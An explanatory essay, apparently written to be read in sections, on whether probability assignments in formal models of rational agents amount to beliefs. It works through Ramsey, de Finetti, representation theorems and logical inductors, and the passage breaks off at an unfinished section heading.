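# Belief as Probability and Belief as Felt Conviction in Models of Rational Agents

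## What is a belief, and what is a probability assignment?

In philosophy, to believe something is to take it to be true. Economists, statisticians and decision theorists often use "belief" to mean a number from 0 to 1, attached to a sentence or an event, that represents how sure an agent is. Both usages appear in formal models of rational agents, where a theorist defines a reasoner mathematically, by its probabilities and the rules that change them, and then describes what it believes. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief. Some hold that it takes a feeling, or at least a readiness to have one, and the mathematics of probability includes neither.

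### Attitudes, episodes and feelings

Suppose Ana believes that there is milk in her fridge. The content of her belief is a proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. An English sentence and its German translation express the same proposition. Believing, hoping and doubting that there is milk in the fridge are different attitudes towards one proposition, so philosophers call them propositional attitudes. Ana's belief is about the fridge, and it is true if and only if there is milk in it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives this account of what beliefs in general are about and when they are true.

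In philosophy, a person believes whatever she regards as true, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). Many of these beliefs are mundane, such as that she has a head or that there is a mug on the desk. This sense of the term is far broader than the everyday one and implies neither faith-like conviction nor doubt. In everyday speech, as Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) point out in *Belief*, "I believe that" often expresses such conviction, and at other times shows that the speaker is unsure.

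Full belief is the all-or-nothing attitude of taking a proposition to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* lists three options for an agent: she can believe the proposition, disbelieve it (believe its negation), or suspend judgement. Credence comes in degrees. Ana may believe both that there is milk in the fridge and that it is still fresh, but be surer of the first. Theorists usually put credence on a scale from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true), with 0.5 meaning that the agent finds truth and falsehood equally likely. One proposal for connecting the two notions is the Lockean thesis, that to believe a proposition is to have a credence in it above some threshold.

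Ana still believes there is milk when she is asleep or working on her tax return. This standing state is a dispositional belief. When the thought that there is milk comes to mind as she fills the kettle, she has an occurrent belief, a present episode. Not everyone counts this episode as a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who identifies believing with a pattern of tendencies may have to say that the passing thought only manifests Ana's belief. The philosopher Declan Smithies, in *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*, counts both the standing state and the episode as ways of believing, on the ground that the same standards of rationality apply to both.

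The last philosophical term is phenomenal character, which is what it is like for a subject to be in a mental state. Pain and hunger, for example, have different phenomenal characters. Smithies holds that being convinced has one too. What it is like for Ana to feel convinced that the milk is there differs from what it is like to feel fairly confident or doubtful. He takes this feeling of conviction to be cognitive, so he does not try to reduce it to bodily sensations, a mental picture of a carton or words in inner speech. The feeling is an episode, so while Ana sleeps without dreaming, she has at most a disposition to feel it.

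### Five accounts of having a belief

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of its functional role, which consists of its typical causes, its effects on behaviour and its interactions with other states. Ana's belief is whatever state in her typically arises from seeing the carton on the shelf, combines with a wish for milky coffee to send her to the fridge, and leads her to conclude that she does not need to go shopping. On this view, it does not matter what the state is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the comparison of a hard drive, which can be plastic or steel as long as it interacts with a computer in the right way.

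Representationalists hold that Ana believes there is milk in the fridge when she has a representation with that content in her mind and it plays the right causal role. Jerry Fodor took such representations to be sentences in an inner "language of thought", while others compare them to maps. *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) gives the example of a thirsty person who believes there is beer in the fridge. The person retrieves the stored representation, does a little practical reasoning with it and walks to the kitchen. The representation has to be available for this kind of use, not just stored.

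Schwitzgebel himself is a dispositionalist. On his account, Ana believes there is milk in the fridge if she is disposed to act and react as people with that belief characteristically do: to go to the fridge when she wants milk, to answer "yes" when someone asks whether there is any, and to be surprised if the shelf is empty. Older dispositionalists focused mainly on outward behaviour. Schwitzgebel adds dispositions to draw conclusions, such as that there is milk in the house, and to have experiences, such as feeling surprise as well as showing it. A person can match this profile of dispositions only partly, so he allows for in-between cases. If Ana bought the milk a week ago and has half forgotten it, there may be no exact moment when she stops believing it is there.

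Interpretationists also start from patterns of behaviour, but from an observer's standpoint. On their view, to believe is to be a system whose behaviour an observer can predict or make sense of by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Someone who credits Ana with a belief about milk and a desire for coffee can easily predict her walk across the kitchen, but could hardly do so from the physics of her muscles. Daniel Dennett, one of the two leading interpretationists, held that having beliefs consists in fitting such a pattern, and he accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would therefore have them. He and Donald Davidson, the other, also accepted that two incompatible interpretations of a subject might fit equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which is right.

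Smithies defends a phenomenal theory of belief. On his view, to believe that there is milk in the fridge is to feel convinced that there is, or to be disposed to feel convinced. If Ana would feel convinced when she considered the question, she believes there is milk, whatever her conviction causes. His main argument concerns imaginary believers whose convictions play none of the usual causal roles.

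These labels overlap. A functionalist can also be a representationalist, as Fodor was, or an interpretationist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, with some caveats, even a dispositionalist can be seen as a functionalist who defines belief by its effects and not its causes. Among the accounts that don't require a feeling, the sharpest disagreement is over what goes on inside the head. Representationalists claim that their account explains more, since retrieving a stored item gives belief a mechanism for moving the body. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, replies that this mechanism is oversimplified. One of his objections can be illustrated with Ana, who presumably believes that there is milk in the fridge, that there is milk in the kitchen, that the fridge is not empty and that it holds fewer than forty cartons. It is unclear which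 of these beliefs she has stored. Representationalists usually answer that she stores a few and can quickly derive the rest, but quickness is a matter of degree, so their account also blurs the boundary between what she believes and what she could work out.

All five accounts count Ana as a believer, because she has the stored record, the habits, the predictability and the feeling. In stranger cases, someone may have some of these without the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, whose constitution is unknown but who becomes an American tax lawyer and football fan and behaves in every way like his neighbours. If he also buys milk, an interpretationist, or a dispositionalist who looks only to behaviour, can already say that he believes there is milk in his fridge. A representationalist would need to know how he works internally, and Smithies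 would need to know whether he ever feels convinced.

A housemate, Ben, might say sincerely and with feeling that there is milk, yet go out to buy more each morning and show no surprise when the fridge is empty. Schwitzgebel's view makes Ben an in-between case of belief, whereas for Smithies he believes there is milk and acts irrationally given that belief.

### Norms on belief

That verdict on Ben depends on the idea that beliefs answer to standards. Smithies proposes that theorists who disagree about the nature of belief can still agree that certain standards of rationality, the doxastic norms, apply to beliefs as such. He lists three kinds:

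- Input norms concern a belief's response to perception. If Ana looks into the fridge and sees milk, and has no reason to distrust her eyes, she should believe that it is there.
- Output norms concern the guidance of action. Given what she believes, she should act in ways that would satisfy her desires, so if she wants milk she should not set off for the shop.
- Interaction norms concern the fit of beliefs with one another. She should not believe both that there is milk in the fridge and that the fridge is empty.

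A state can be subject to a norm without obeying it. Many functionalists build some obedience into the definition of belief, so that a state with no tendency to respond to evidence or guide action sensibly would not count. Smithies does not require any obedience, but he does exclude some states that carry information. For example, a speaker's mind may contain representations of the syntactic rules of her language, but nobody thinks her irrational if they fail to cohere with her opinions about syntax. Smithies calls these representations "subdoxastic", a term he takes from Stephen Stich, and does not count them as beliefs. If an agent can represent something without believing it, the numbers inside a formal agent may not be its beliefs.

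### The mathematics of a probability assignment

A probability assignment is a function that gives each sentence or event a number from 0 to 1. The usual construction begins with a set $W$ of possible worlds, where a "world" needs to specify only the features that are relevant to the question at hand. A proposition is then a subset of $W$, namely the set of worlds in which it is true. The function $P$ obeys the laws of probability if it satisfies three axioms:

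1. $P(A) \geq 0$ for every proposition $A$.
2. $P(W) = 1$.
3. If $A$ and $B$ cannot both be true, then $P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B)$.

For infinite sets of worlds, mathematicians usually extend the third axiom to countably many mutually exclusive propositions. An assignment that satisfies the axioms is called coherent.

Ana's four worlds differ in whether there is milk in the fridge and whether there is an empty carton in the recycling bin. Suppose she assigns them the following probabilities.

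| | Empty carton in the bin | No carton in the bin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk in the fridge | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| No milk in the fridge | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The probability of milk is the sum of the probabilities of the two worlds that contain it, 0.10 + 0.70 = 0.80. Exactly one of "milk" and "no milk" is true in each world, so their probabilities have to add up to 1. Someone who gave them probabilities of 0.80 and 0.30 would be incoherent. So would someone who gave "milk in the fridge and a carton in the bin" a higher probability than "milk in the fridge", because the second is true in every world where the first is true.

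Now Ana looks in the bin and finds an empty carton. The conditional probability of $B$ given $A$ is

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)}, \quad \text{provided } P(A) > 0.$$

Ana's conditional probability for milk, given a carton in the bin, is 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.40. Conditioning is the rule that an agent who learns exactly $A$ should adopt her old conditional probabilities given $A$ as her new probabilities. When Ana learns that there is a carton in the bin, she deletes the worlds without one and divides the probabilities of the remaining worlds by 0.25, so that they sum to 1 again. Her probability for milk falls from 0.80 to 0.40. If the bin had been empty, it would have risen to 0.70 / 0.75, or about 0.93.

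Theorists can also assign probabilities to sentences instead of sets of worlds. Different sentences can pick out the same set of worlds, as "there is milk" and "it is not the case that there is no milk" do. A coherent assignment, one that satisfies the probability axioms, still gives logically equivalent sentences the same probability and every logical truth probability 1. No human meets this standard, which is called logical omniscience. Logical inductors, formal agents that assign probabilities to sentences not yet proved, meet it only in the limit.

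Smithies describes probability theory and decision theory as attempts to state the doxastic norms precisely, though the fit is incomplete. The probability axioms make the interaction norms more precise. Conditioning covers part of the input norms. It determines how Ana should revise her probabilities once she has learned that there is a carton in the bin, but not whether a glimpse of something white entitles her to count that as learned. The output norms also require decision theory, which adds the desires and actions that the axioms leave out.

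### Three questions under one word

Saying that a formal agent "believes with probability 0.8" that there is milk conflates three questions: what the numbers are, what they measure, and whether having them is enough for believing.

The numbers are values of a function that may or may not satisfy the three axioms of probability. We could describe that function completely without knowing whether it represents anyone's credences.

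What the probabilities measure depends on how someone uses the function. Suppose a survey of 100 kitchens finds milk and a discarded carton in 10, milk and no carton in 70, a carton but no milk in 15, and neither in 5. Divided by 100, these counts reproduce Ana's table. They are coherent, and conditioning on a carton in the bin means considering only the 25 kitchens that have one, 10 of which have milk. Yet the table now shows proportions of kitchens, not anyone's opinion. The axioms are a norm that a person's credences can violate, whereas proportions always satisfy them. If the survey's figures fail to add up, somebody has miscounted.

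Even if the numbers belong to Ana, they could measure several things about her. Standard treatments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, equate her degree of belief with the most that she would pay, or should pay, for a bet that returns one unit if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. If her degree of belief is 0.80, she would or should pay up to 80 cents for a bet that returns a dollar. The number then describes either how she would behave or how she rationally should. It might instead be meant to measure how confident she feels, which can differ from what she would pay, because she may refuse on principle to bet and still feel as sure about the milk as anyone.

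Rival accounts of belief apply different tests for whether having probability assignments is enough for believing. A kitchen computer might store 0.80 beside the sentence "there is milk in the fridge" and condition correctly whenever a sensor reports a carton in the bin. A representationalist would ask whether the computer uses the sentence in reasoning and choice or only stores it. A functionalist would ask about the whole role, including what the number makes the computer do, and an interpretationist would ask whether ascribing beliefs and desires to the computer helps anyone predict its behavior. Mandelbaum and Ballarini report that much of the classic literature counted thermostats and chess computers as believers only on a strongly dispositionalist view, or only in a derivative sense. They add that large language models may qualify under a wider range of theories if their representations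 turn out to be complex enough. Smithies's theory requires that a believer feel convinced or be disposed to feel convinced. Without that, the computer would believe nothing, even if it stored more sentences, updated them flawlessly and ordered the milk by itself.

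## Why did the mathematical tradition leave feeling out?

David Hume gave the best-known account of belief as a matter of feeling. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that believing something differs from merely thinking of it in how vividly we conceive it, because the content stays the same when we come to believe what we had only imagined. He described two people reading the same book, one as a romance and the other as a true history. Both follow the same events in the same order, but the second reader conceives of them more vividly. On his view, a belief is a lively idea that gets its liveliness from something present to the senses or memory.

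Hume's theory also allowed belief to come in degrees. Suppose a die has one figure on four faces and another on two. On Hume's account, someone throwing the die expects the first figure more strongly because the four faces combine their influence on her mind and the other two cancel only part of it. The strength of her belief is the liveliness that remains, which is two faces' worth out of six. But the probability of the first figure is four in six, so Hume had no reason to expect degrees of felt belief to behave like probabilities.

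### Can a feeling supply the number?

In *Truth and Probability* (1926), the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey wanted a logic of partial belief, so he had to explain what a belief "two-thirds of certainty" could be. He considered defining degree of belief as the intensity of a feeling of conviction, but objected that the intensities of feelings are hard to put numbers on. He also thought the view plainly false, since our strongest beliefs often come with practically no feeling: "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted."

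Ramsey also held that a scale of belief needs some equivalent of addition, which better instruments alone would not provide. Two rods laid end to end have a length equal to the sum of their separate lengths. We can rank minerals by hardness and give diamond a 10, but that number is arbitrary because nothing we do with minerals corresponds to adding hardnesses. For a feeling, Ramsey thought the only available unit was the smallest difference its owner can notice. Yet he saw no reason why the step from 0.2 to 0.3, say, should contain as many noticeable differences as the step from 0.7 to 0.8. Psychologists have since found other ways to scale sensations, such as asking people to assign numbers to loudness directly, so Ramsey was too quick to say that there was only one unit. But none of these methods makes it likely that felt confidence in a proposition and in its negation will sum to a constant.

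The objection that some beliefs come with no feeling is easier to answer. Someone crossing a familiar bridge feels nothing about whether it will hold, but she would feel convinced if she considered the question. On a theory like Smithies's, that disposition is enough for belief. Ramsey can't easily object to appealing to what she would feel, because his own account relies on the same kind of conditional. He compares a belief to a lump of arsenic, which is poisonous even if nobody ever eats it.

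This reply still does not give us a way to measure degrees of belief. A disposition to feel convinced could be strong because the feeling comes readily or because it would be intense when it came. One person may easily become mildly confident, while another becomes intensely convinced only after an hour's thought. Even if we chose one of these measures, it would at most let us rank propositions. Ramsey conceded that the difference between believing and not believing might well lie in introspectible feelings, but he denied that believing more firmly consists in having more of them. So the dispositional reply may save a theory of full belief, but it does not explain what makes a credence 0.8 rather than 0.7.

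### Belief as a basis of action

Ramsey proposed that the degree of a belief is, roughly, the extent to which we are prepared to act on it. A feeling might still underlie that readiness, but he saw no need to identify it. He compared this to early work on electricity, in which experimenters called a current larger or smaller according to how far it deflected a magnetic needle, though they could only guess at what a current was.

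His example is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks, without being sure, that one road is right. She sets off, and sees someone across the fields whom she could ask. The surer she is of her road, the shorter the detour she will make. Let $r$ be the value to her of arriving at the right place, $w$ the value of arriving at the wrong one, and $f(d)$ the cost of walking a distance $d$ to ask. If she doesn't ask, her prospects are worth $pr + (1-p)w$, where $p$ is her credence that she is on the right road. If she asks, she is certain to arrive, but pays for the walk, which gives $r - f(d)$. At the longest distance she would walk, the two are equal, so

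$$p = 1 - \frac{f(d)}{r - w}.$$

If the right place is worth 10 to her, the wrong one 0, and the longest walk she would accept has a disvalue of 2, her credence is 0.8. This calculation assumes that she maximises expected utility, weighting each outcome's value by her credence in it. Ramsey knew that people don't always do this. He claimed only that the psychology was approximately true, and compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which is still useful although physicists know it is false.

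A bet is a simpler version of the same choice. Someone only just willing to risk one unit to win two has a credence of 1/3, because at that credence her expected loss, 2/3 × 1, equals her expected gain, 1/3 × 2. Ramsey considered betting a fundamentally sound but inexact measure of belief. An extra pound means less to a rich person than to a poor one, some people enjoy gambling and others hate it, and the offer of a bet may itself change someone's opinion. Small stakes reduce the first problem, but people may not bother to think about them.

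To avoid relying on money, Ramsey had to measure values and credences together, from preferences alone. He started with an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth or falsity makes no difference in itself to how much the person values a world. ("Ethically" has no moral sense here.) The proposition that a fan's football team will win is not neutral, since she would enjoy a party more after a win. If she prefers a party on condition that they win to a party on condition that they lose, she need not expect them to win. The proposition that a stranger's coin will land heads is a better choice.

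Suppose Ana would prefer a day at the sea to an evening at home, but does not care whether she gets the sea on heads and home on tails, or the other way round. Ramsey defines this as a credence of 1/2 in heads. The coin can now calibrate her values. If she is indifferent between that gamble and a film for certain, the film lies halfway between the other two, so we can put home at 0, the film at 50 and the sea at 100. If a coin toss between the film and the sea is worth exactly as much to her as a picnic, the picnic gets 75. Finally, we offer her a choice between a picnic for certain and a gamble that gives her the sea if it rained in Lisbon yesterday and home if it did not. If she is indifferent, her credence in the rain is

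$$\frac{75 - 0}{100 - 0} = 0.75.$$

Ramsey measures a person's degree of belief without asking how confident she feels. He calculates it as the ratio between two differences in value, which takes the place of laying rods end to end to measure length.

He went on to sketch a proof that credences defined in this way obey the laws of probability whenever the person's preferences are consistent. Someone who broke the laws would choose differently depending on how her options were described. She would also be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that she accepts one by one and together lose her money whatever happens. For example, someone might have a credence of 0.80 that there is milk in the fridge and 0.30 that there is none. She would consider 80 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if there is milk, and 30 cents a fair price for one that pays a dollar if there isn't. She would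 buy both for $1.10 and get back one dollar. If her credences were 0.60 and 0.30, a bookmaker would buy the tickets from her instead, paying 90 cents for a guaranteed dollar.

If an agent's prices are coherent, a bookmaker cannot guarantee a profit from her, at least with finitely many bets. Each ticket costs exactly its expected payout, so any combination has an expected gain of zero, which would be impossible if it lost money in every possible world. The test detects only inconsistency, so someone who has just emptied the fridge can still give a credence of 0.80 to there being milk in it and avoid a guaranteed loss, as long as she gives 0.20 to there being none. The criterion for a logical inductor weakens this test by ruling out exploitation only by traders whose strategies can be computed efficiently.

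The Dutch book also helps explain why feeling dropped out of the mathematics. The first bettor loses ten cents because of her prices. If she felt 0.80 confident of milk and 0.30 confident of no milk, on some scale of feeling, but priced her tickets at 0.75 and 0.25, nobody could exploit her. So the argument gives her no reason to make her feelings obey the axioms unless those feelings determine how she acts.

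Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, reached a similar position independently. In his essay *Foresight* (1937), a person's probability for an event is the price $p$ at which she would exchange a sure sum $pS$ for a claim to the sum $S$ if the event occurs. Her opponent chooses $S$ after hearing the price and may make it negative, which turns her from a buyer into a seller, so she risks losing out if she sets the price too high or too low. Unlike Ramsey, de Finetti worked with money, and he assumed the sums were small. He later offered a definition that needs no opponent. The person names a number $x$ and receives a penalty of $(1-x)^2$ if the event occurs and $x^2$ if it does not. If her credence is 0.8, her expected penalty is lowest when she names 0.8, at 0.16, compared with 0.20 if she names 1.

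### What a representation theorem proves

Ramsey's construction is an early representation theorem. In the general form given by Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, such a theorem begins with constraints on preferences. One of them is usually transitivity: someone who prefers the sea to a picnic and a picnic to a film must prefer the sea to the film. Others are more technical. If a person's preferences meet all the constraints, there is exactly one probability function which, combined with a utility function, ranks her options by expected utility in the order in which she prefers them. (The utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.)

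This considerable result shows how a person can be represented, but the representation may be false of her. Meacham and Weisberg point out that their bank's cash machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler in peril and knows how to put her there, yet he still prefers the course that keeps her safe. Because the theorem takes only preferences as its input, it assigns him his old credences. The theorem doesn't rule out such a state, so a critic who says that no mind could be in it is making a further, substantial claim about how minds work.

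Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, found that the theorem's probability function is unique only if we assume that the person maximises expected utility. We can replace every probability $p$ with $9p + 1$, so that the scale runs from 1 to 10, and change the decision rule to match. The old rule multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results. The new rule multiplies each utility by the rescaled number and subtracts the utility once before adding up the results.

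Suppose Ana is deciding whether to stop at the shop on her way home. Going straight home is worth 5 to her if there is milk in the fridge and 0 if there is none, while stopping is worth 3 either way.

| | Probabilities, expected utility | Rescaled numbers, adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | 0.80 | 8.2 |
| No milk | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Certainty | 1 | 10 |
| Go straight home | 0.80 × 5 + 0.20 × 0 = 4 | (8.2 × 5 − 5) + (2.8 × 0 − 0) = 36 |
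| Stop at the shop | 1 × 3 = 3 | 10 × 3 − 3 = 27 |

For every option Ana could face, the score on the right is nine times the score on the left, so the two columns always rank her options alike. But the rescaled numbers are incoherent, because those for milk and no milk add up to 11, while certainty gets 10. If Ana's preferences fit both columns equally well, they alone cannot show that her credences obey the laws of probability.

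Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argue in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007) that a theorist must say what credences are before showing that they should obey the probability axioms. A proof about betting prices is irrelevant if betting prices are not credences. Eriksson and Hájek reject de Finetti's reduction of credence to betting behaviour, Richard Jeffrey's use of betting to measure it, and Ramsey's analysis in terms of preference. They conclude that credence is a primitive concept, which we understand through the theory of rational belief and decision in which it figures. This view avoids the counterexamples to the definitions, and science uses some undefined terms successfully. But it does not settle Zynda's question of whether 0.80 describes Ana any better than 8.2 does.

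Meacham and Weisberg object to two ways of linking the theorem to people's minds. If the link is an empirical claim that people's actual credences are the ones the theorem assigns, the evidence is against it. People who would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries often won't do so to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. Experiments have found regular violations of the theorem's constraints, including transitivity. Beliefs also have effects that preferences don't reveal clearly, as when someone who knows that cockroaches are harmless leaves the room to avoid one. If the link is instead a definition, so that "credence" just means whatever the theorem assigns, people who violate the constraints have no credences. People who do have credences would maximise expected utility by definition, so telling them that they should would be pointless.

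A defender of Ramsey can reply that expected utility theory is approximately true of how people choose. Meacham and Weisberg answer that rival theories, such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, predict human choices better at the same level of abstraction. This answer damages expected utility theory as psychology, but it does less harm to Ramsey's broader idea, because a theorist could adopt a better rule for how people choose and still infer their credences from their choices.

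*Ramsey's Representation Theorem* traces much of the misunderstanding of Ramsey to a failure to distinguish measuring credences from justifying the laws they should obey, and partly blames Ramsey himself. The charge that his theory makes the norms trivial applies to someone who uses the theorem to define credence. Someone who already has credences on other grounds could use it to measure them where the constraints hold, and the norms would keep their force.

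### Two scales or two minds?

The best reply to Zynda's example is that his two columns may describe the same credences. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a recent draft paper, makes the case by analogy with length. We normally add lengths, so rods of 2 and 3 metres laid end to end make one of 5 metres. But we could record each length as a power of ten, writing $10^2$ and $10^3$, and multiply them to get $10^5$. Only the format has changed. In the same way, 8.2 can represent the same credence as 0.80, as long as we use the right rule for combining numbers on its scale.

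On this view, credences are psychological quantities that help to cause preferences, and we use numbers to describe them. The coherence requirement then means that a rational person's credences must have a structure that a probability function can represent accurately. It is no objection that another function can also represent them. In a 2008 paper, Hájek had anticipated the charge that the rival representations were not really rivals, and answered that a function that violates the axioms is not a probability function. That is true, but it matters only if a person's credences can have just one correct numerical representation, and few people would say that lengths have only one.

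Other ways of matching preferences are harder to dismiss as a change of format. Suppose Ana gives rain and dry weather a probability of 0.5 each and values every prize the same in both. Bea gives rain 0.8 and dry weather 0.2, but values any given prize four times as much when it is dry. Suppose also that Bea's utilities are Ana's multiplied by 0.625 for rain and 2.5 for dry weather. Since 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5, Ana and Bea have the same preferences among all such gambles, even though only Bea expects rain. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* accepts that this is a real psychological difference, because Ana gives a prize the same utility in both kinds of weather and Bea doesn't, so no rule that converts each of Ana's utility values into a single new value could produce Bea's. Standard theorems avoid the problem by assuming that a prize is worth the same whatever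 the weather. If that assumption fails, we need some fact besides Bea's preferences to tell us what she believes, and how sure she feels might be evidence of it.

### What the numbers stand for

In *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, Elliott (2024) divides theories of what such numbers represent into two families. On what he calls the epistemic approach, we can represent someone's beliefs numerically because the beliefs are related to one another in the right way. The simplest version starts with comparisons, such as that Ana is more confident of milk than of rain, and assigns numbers that preserve the order. A number stands for a proposition's place in that system of confidence. On the decision-theoretic approach, which goes back to Ramsey, we can use numbers because beliefs combine with desires in an orderly way to produce preferences. A number then stands for the weight that a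 belief carries against desires when the person chooses.

The epistemic and decision-theoretic approaches can differ on whether two agents have the same credences. Suppose one person has a credence of 0.60 that there is milk, another has a credence of 0.90, and neither has a view on anything else. Both are more confident that there is milk than that there isn't, so their comparisons are identical, and on the simplest epistemic approach the two numbers mean the same thing. But only the second person would pay 75 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if there is milk. Elliott prefers the decision-theoretic approach for most work in the Bayesian tradition, which models belief with probabilities, because Bayesian theories routinely depend on such differences. He allows that epistemic approaches can use more than a simple ordering, though he finds the richer versions underdeveloped. He also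 thinks an epistemic approach may suit some purposes better.

Neither approach makes feeling part of the definition of credence. If credence is a place in an ordering of confidence, that confidence could still be felt. Elliott notes that some people understand degrees of belief as the intensity of a feeling of confidence, though he takes them to be attitudes that can operate without our noticing them. On the decision-theoretic approach, however, a feeling could at most help cause the weight a belief carries in choice. An agent that felt nothing would have the same credences as one that felt conviction, provided both gave their beliefs the same weight.

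## Is a probability a belief if the agent wants nothing and does nothing?

If a credence is the weight a belief carries in choice, a logical inductor is a difficult case because it never chooses anything. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a sequence of daily price lists for logical sentences that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. A share in a sentence is worth a dollar if the sentence is true, and a deductive process supplies more proved sentences each day. A trader is a rule for buying and selling these shares, and it exploits the prices if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The prices become coherent in the limit, so Garrabrant and colleagues speak "as if the prices in a market represent the beliefs of a reasoner".

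"Logical Induction" says that its algorithm is not a decision-making algorithm, meaning that it doesn't choose what to think about. Someone curious about Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, can't tell the inductor to concentrate on it. The inductor also makes no decisions in the ordinary sense. Its only output is the next list of prices, and nothing in its definition makes one outcome better for it than another.

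### The missing half of the role

The prices in a logical inductor fill two parts of the role that functionalists assign to belief. First, they have the right sort of causes. Once the deductive process has supplied a proof, anyone could profit by buying the proved sentence for less than a dollar, so its price has to rise towards 1. If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, their prices approach 1 even when the proofs arrive much later. And if the late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the $n$th digit is a 7" settles near 0.10. Second, the prices interact as beliefs should, since traders can exploit lasting inconsistencies between them.

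The inductor could even have something like perception. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their framework would work just as well if some of its basic sentences described the bits of a webcam image. But a price affects only later prices, not behaviour. In Smithies's terms, the input and interaction norms apply to the prices, but there is no behaviour for the output norms to apply to.

Some functionalists might accept two parts out of three. It is harder to do so if belief and desire are defined together, as they are for Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. In *Inquiry* (1984), Stalnaker gives roughly these definitions:

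- Someone desires that P if she is inclined to do things that would probably make P true, provided her beliefs are correct.
- Someone believes that P if she is inclined to do things that would probably get her what she wants, provided P is true and her other beliefs are correct.

If Ana wants milk, her walk to the fridge is evidence that she believes there is milk in it. If she wanted to avoid the sight of milk, the same belief would keep her out of the kitchen. Her behaviour is therefore evidence about her beliefs and desires together, and we can't infer either without assuming something about the other.

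This definition doesn't work for an agent with no desires. If we say that whatever the agent does satisfies all its desires, since it has none to frustrate, then it believes every sentence and its negation. If we say that the definition applies only to agents that want something, then the inductor believes nothing. Neither reading gives the inductor a credence of 0.10 about a digit of π.

Stalnaker's view of content adds a second difficulty. He takes propositions to be sets of possible worlds, so all true sentences of arithmetic express the same one. On his view, a mathematician who is unsure about Goldbach's conjecture is really unsure which proposition the sentence expresses. We would also have to reinterpret the inductor's prices as about sentences rather than numbers.

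In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), Lewis defines mental terms using commonplaces about the mind, such as that people who want something tend to do what they believe will get it. He joins these into one long statement and replaces the mental terms with variables. If we simplify to two terms, the result is a condition $T(x, y)$, and "belief" and "desire" name the two states that jointly satisfy it. Lewis compares this to a detective reconstructing a crime committed by X, Y and Z before he knows who they are. If there was no Y, much of what the detective said about X is false.

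Lewis allowed that the states might satisfy most, but not all, of the commonplaces, so a defender of the inductor could argue that its prices fit enough of them. This argument is plausible only if we count the commonplaces about evidence and inference and ignore the many that connect belief with wanting and doing.

The inductor's inaction is a less serious shortcoming than its lack of desires. A completely paralysed mathematician still wants to prove her theorem and would act on that desire if she could move, so Stalnaker and Lewis can both count her as a believer. They can't easily accommodate an agent that doesn't prefer any outcome to any other.

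### Is a price an offer to trade?

One could reply that the inductor does have a disposition to act. Garrabrant and colleagues explain a price of 50 cents by saying that anyone may buy a share from the reasoner, or sell it one, for 50 cents. Being ready to trade looks like such a disposition, and de Finetti defined a person's probabilities in much the same way.

But nobody can literally accept the offer. The traders exist only as calculations inside the algorithm, which looks for prices at which they would not trade, except perhaps to buy at almost a dollar or sell at almost nothing. If a real person offered the inductor 80 cents for a share, nothing would happen, because it has no means of receiving an offer. It therefore lacks even a disposition to trade that is never triggered, in the way that Ramsey's arsenic is poisonous even if nobody eats it.

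Suppose a programmer connects the agent to an exchange, so that it buys and sells at its prices. That would still not make its probabilities beliefs. A vending machine sells crisps for a dollar without having an opinion about what they are worth. We can infer Ana's confidence from her price for a ticket because she would rather have more money than less. If she didn't care about money, she might trade at 80 cents or at 20, and neither price would measure her confidence.

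A better version of the reply attributes a goal to the algorithm itself. On day $n$ the algorithm combines its simulated traders into one and searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain no more than $2^{-n}$ dollars, which keeps the total gain below a dollar forever. Perhaps we could say that the inductor desires to limit the trader's profits and acts on that desire by setting prices. But the limit holds under every assignment of truth and falsehood to the sentences. The prices serve the supposed desire equally well whether a given sentence is true or false, so by Stalnaker's test they don't show that the inductor believes it. Similarly, if Ana would be glad to have another carton whatever is in her fridge, buying one doesn't show what she thinks is in there.

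Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism is more flexible, because it requires only a good enough match to the typical profile of a believer. Someone who believes a theorem is disposed to assert it, rely on it in proofs, draw consequences from it and feel surprised by an apparent counterexample. The inductor has some of the dispositions to draw consequences, because its price for one sentence affects its prices for others. It has no dispositions to speak or act, and nothing in its definition gives it dispositions to feel. Schwitzgebel could at most call it an in-between case that matches the profile rather poorly.

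An interpretationist would ask whether ascribing beliefs to the inductor helps us predict what it will do. It does, because we can predict a price of about 0.10 for a distant digit of π by asking what a sensible reasoner would think, without tracing thousands of simulated trades. But apart from a general wish to get the probabilities right, ascribing desires to the inductor hardly helps us predict it. Dennett's chess machine is a better candidate for having beliefs, because we predict its moves by supposing that it wants to win.

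### What a representationalist would find

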